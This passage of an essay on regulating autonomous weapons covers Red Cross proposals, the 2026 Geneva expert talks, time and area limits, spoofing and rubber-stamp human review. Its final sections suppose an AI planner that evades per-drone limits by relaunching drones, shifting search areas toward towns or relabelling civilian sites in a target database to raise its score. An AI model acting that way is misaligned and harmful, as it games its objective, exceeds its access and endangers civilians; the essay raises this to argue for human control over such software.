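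Even an obedient system can misidentify the scenario it is in. In Devitt's example, a ground vehicle is 95 percent confident it has found an enemy truck, but the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it. Investigators can still use the document afterwards to find out who authorised the attack and what that person knew.

### The Red Cross proposals

The Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a combination of bans and limits since 2021. It wants states to prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons, those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that people design or use to attack human beings. For the rest, it proposes limits on:

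- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by their nature
- the duration, area and scale of use
- the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present
- the way people and machines work together, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

A weapon confined to objects that are military by nature, such as armoured vehicles, doesn't have to determine whether a propane tank is being used for military purposes, though it can still misidentify a tractor as an armoured vehicle. The ban on attacking people removes the problem of recognising surrender, at least when no crew is standing beside the target.

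The limits on duration, area and scale work together. Suppose that civilian vehicles that the weapon would mistake for military ones turn up at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The number it can expect to meet is this rate multiplied by the area and the time:

| Area | Time | Expected mistaken matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 0.4 |
| 10 km² | 24 hours | 4.8 |
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 4 |
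| 100 km² | 24 hours | 48 |

Limiting the scale of an attack caps the number of vehicles hit by mistake. For example, a weapon with two missiles can hit at most two vehicles, however many it misidentifies. The rate at which it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets also depends on the situation in which it is used, and is zero where there are no civilian vehicles. An armed force can't measure this rate exactly in advance, but it can still expect roughly a tenth of the mistakes if it limits the weapon to a tenth of the area.

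The Red Cross has not proposed a limit in hours or square kilometres, because no single figure would suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a town. The ship's gun may need to stay on for weeks, and it can do so fairly safely because almost nothing else at sea looks like an incoming missile. Without figures, however, a commander under pressure has to decide how long a weapon may stay on, and may have a strong reason to allow a long time.

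### What the experts agreed in September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the convention that also produced the 1996 mine standards. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair drafted a text, which the group revised from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

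The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!. The report describes the characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes these parts but considers the text significantly weakened. Certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on removing references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also now covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law.

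Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article that relays The Washington Post, describes how this happened. Three sources familiar with the closed meetings said that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day getting provisions removed. One would have required a person to check AI-identified military targets before an attack. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, twice as many as others, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. The sources are anonymous and may have opposed the changes, but their account of what was removed largely matches Human Rights Watch's.

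The loss of "predictability" matters most for limits of time and place, because the value of a two-hour window depends on people knowing roughly what the weapon might do in that time. References to design also matter, because a timer sealed inside a munition is harder to ignore than a time limit in an order.

### The two-year mandate

The convention's review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that states agreed to continue work for another two years, under a new mandate for the group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once.

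Most states wanted to go further, and about 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, and because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, a single objection can block a proposal. In October, a call for negotiations had won the support of 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough.

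### A new treaty or existing law

Supporters of a treaty argue that the general rules rely too much on judgements that users of autonomous weapons can't make well. A specific rule would replace some of those judgements with requirements that engineers can design for and inspectors can test, as the mine standards did. The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

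Richard Lennane, a Red Cross adviser quoted by Glavcom, cites chemical and biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as evidence that global treaties affect what armed forces do. The precedents are real but not very close, because a soldier can recognise a mine by sight, while nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone's operator or its software chose the target, and a software update can quickly change which of them does.

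States on the other side hold that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, so an unlawful attack is unlawful whether or not a machine selected the target. They have also argued that better sensors and more precise attacks could spare civilians, and that a broad ban might rule out weapons less harmful than those in use now. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the United States might have to develop such weapons if its competitors did.

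The argument from existing law is right about what is forbidden but less clear about how a commander can comply. A commander who must assess beforehand every attack a weapon might make can do so only if the weapon's behaviour is reasonably predictable. A state that relies on the existing rules therefore seems to need predictability at least as much as a state that wants new ones. It could reply that the word "predictability" adds nothing because the law already implies it, or that nobody has a good measure of predictability for learned systems. The second reply is fair, but it is also a reason to limit missions to short periods and small areas, which require less prediction.

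Vague terms make compromise easier. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several standards. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the 42 states "meaningful human control". A ship's gun and a drone that hunts for trucks could probably both satisfy any of these, depending on who was judging. The negotiators of 1907 were more specific, requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them.

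### Lost links and false positions

Clocks, ammunition limits and batteries still work when an enemy jams the radio. Some armed forces deliberately let weapons attack without a communications link. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's account of the test in which drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The drones were cut off from this link and then relied on onboard AI to find and attack targets. Under the US rule, that would be acceptable only within the time and area the commander intended.

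An area limit fails if the weapon miscalculates its position. Many drones find their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can imitate with a stronger transmitter. In June 2017, receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport on land. If the same technique shifts a drone's calculated position 5 kilometres to the west, the drone will stay inside its boundary according to its own calculations but search an area 5 kilometres too far east.

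The drone can navigate without satellites by measuring its own movements, but small errors accumulate. Suppose it is allowed to attack only inside a square 10 kilometres on each side, and its position error grows by up to 1 kilometre per hour. After two hours it may be 2 kilometres off in any direction. To be sure of staying inside, it must keep 2 kilometres from each edge, which leaves a square of 6 by 6 kilometres, or 36 percent of the original area. After five hours no safe area is left, so the drone also needs a time limit to keep the area limit reliable.

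Cameras that compare the ground with stored images can correct the error, as long as the ground still looks like the images. If the system's clock takes its time from satellites, an enemy who controls the signal can make a two-hour mission last much longer. A simple internal timer avoids this, and the battery's limited charge provides a second limit.

The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure and requires tests against an adversary who adapts. Testers can include only the tricks they have thought of, so the safest limits rely least on information from outside the weapon.

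### The same weapon again and again

A two-hour limit on each flight doesn't limit the campaign. If a unit launches a new drone whenever the last one expires, it has a drone over the area all day. In the example with 10 square kilometres, each flight would meet an average of 0.4 civilian vehicles that it would mistake for military ones, so twelve flights would meet 4.8, as many as one 24-hour flight. Similarly, an army can replace its landmines every month and keep a field closed for years while every mine complies with the 30-day standard.

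Short flights still have an advantage if someone makes a new decision before each launch. An officer who learns at noon that refugees are on the road can cancel the next flight, while a drone with a 24-hour limit would carry on. The advantage disappears if the officer launches a drone every two hours without new information, or if software launches them instead.

One remedy is to require a recent picture of the area and a check on what the last drone hit before the relaunch. Another is to cap flights or attacks per week and let only a more senior commander raise the cap. Both slow operations, but they provide little restraint when the commander wants continuous coverage and the next rank up agrees.

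A force can also move an approved weapon somewhere new. The US directive requires a new senior review if the targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Someone must judge whether a difference is substantial, and the people best placed to notice it may be those who need the weapon soon. A model trained in forests can therefore end up in use in a desert without anyone deliberately breaking a rule.

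### When a person only approves

Human review can become a formality without any change to the rules. According to Homeland Security Newswire, US Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, with the help of AI-assisted systems. At that rate, twenty reviewers dividing the targets among themselves and working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each, with a new target arriving every 86 seconds. Staff had probably examined many of the targets before the war, so these figures aren't evidence that anyone skipped a check. But when software can propose targets faster than people can study them, the time available to review each one shrinks quickly.

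An armed force could measure whether its reviewers are checking targets. If tests show that the software is wrong about 5 percent of targets, reviewers who see 1,000 proposals should reject around 50. If they reject only one, they are approving the list without checking it. Airport security services test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray screen. A headquarters could insert false targets in the same way, if it could very reliably remove them before anyone fired.

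Sincere and well-trained people also make mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a platoon of US Rangers during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two of his own soldiers. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped.

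Ramos nevertheless wants a person to make the decision in close combat on land, because that decision requires judging what people intend. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where little could cause them to misidentify a target. His case shows that a reviewer adds less protection when every source of information contains the same mistake. It supports human approval no more strongly than it supports a limit on the situation of use that keeps weapons away from places where friends, enemies and civilians are close together.

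A weapon's official category can hide how little the human role restrains it. Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A unit that is being defeated and has no radio links may find it easy to suspend that policy.

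Oversight also needs staff. In October 2026 the GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said the requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the deployed system. The division that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

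### Which systems the limits can hold

Limits of time, place and target don't refute the first two premises of the sceptical argument, but they do refute the third. A landmine is used for someone else's end and has no goal of its own that would make it stop on the thirtieth day, but it stops anyway if the mechanism works. The limit that stops it is neither a proxy goal nor a penalty, although the third premise holds that any added rule must be one or the other. The premise failed for time budgets and bans on targets for the same reason. A limit on targets still depends on the weapon recognising them.

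The fourth premise concerns only planners. For fixed-rule weapons and drones with learned recognition, the difficulties are faults, deception and users who relaunch them or extend the limits. A weapon that continues to learn after deployment is an intermediate case. Homeland Security Newswire points out that certification may become uncertain once such a weapon adapts to conditions its testers never saw. What the weapon classifies as a truck may change, which would also change the effect of a limit on targets but would not affect a separate two-hour timer.

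Whether a limit restrains a planner depends on who controls the limit. Suppose a planner commands fifty drones, each with a sealed two-hour clock. It can't make any of them fly for three hours, but it can launch another drone, propose a new search area closer to a town or, if it has access to the target database, relabel a civilian antenna as a radar. Every drone would comply with its own limits while the planner kept using the fleet to raise its score.

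*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that states should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. The software would then be subject to the same reviews. It would still have to be unable to change its own limits, so people would need to hold the authority to launch, set the boundaries of each search area and prevent the software from editing the target database.
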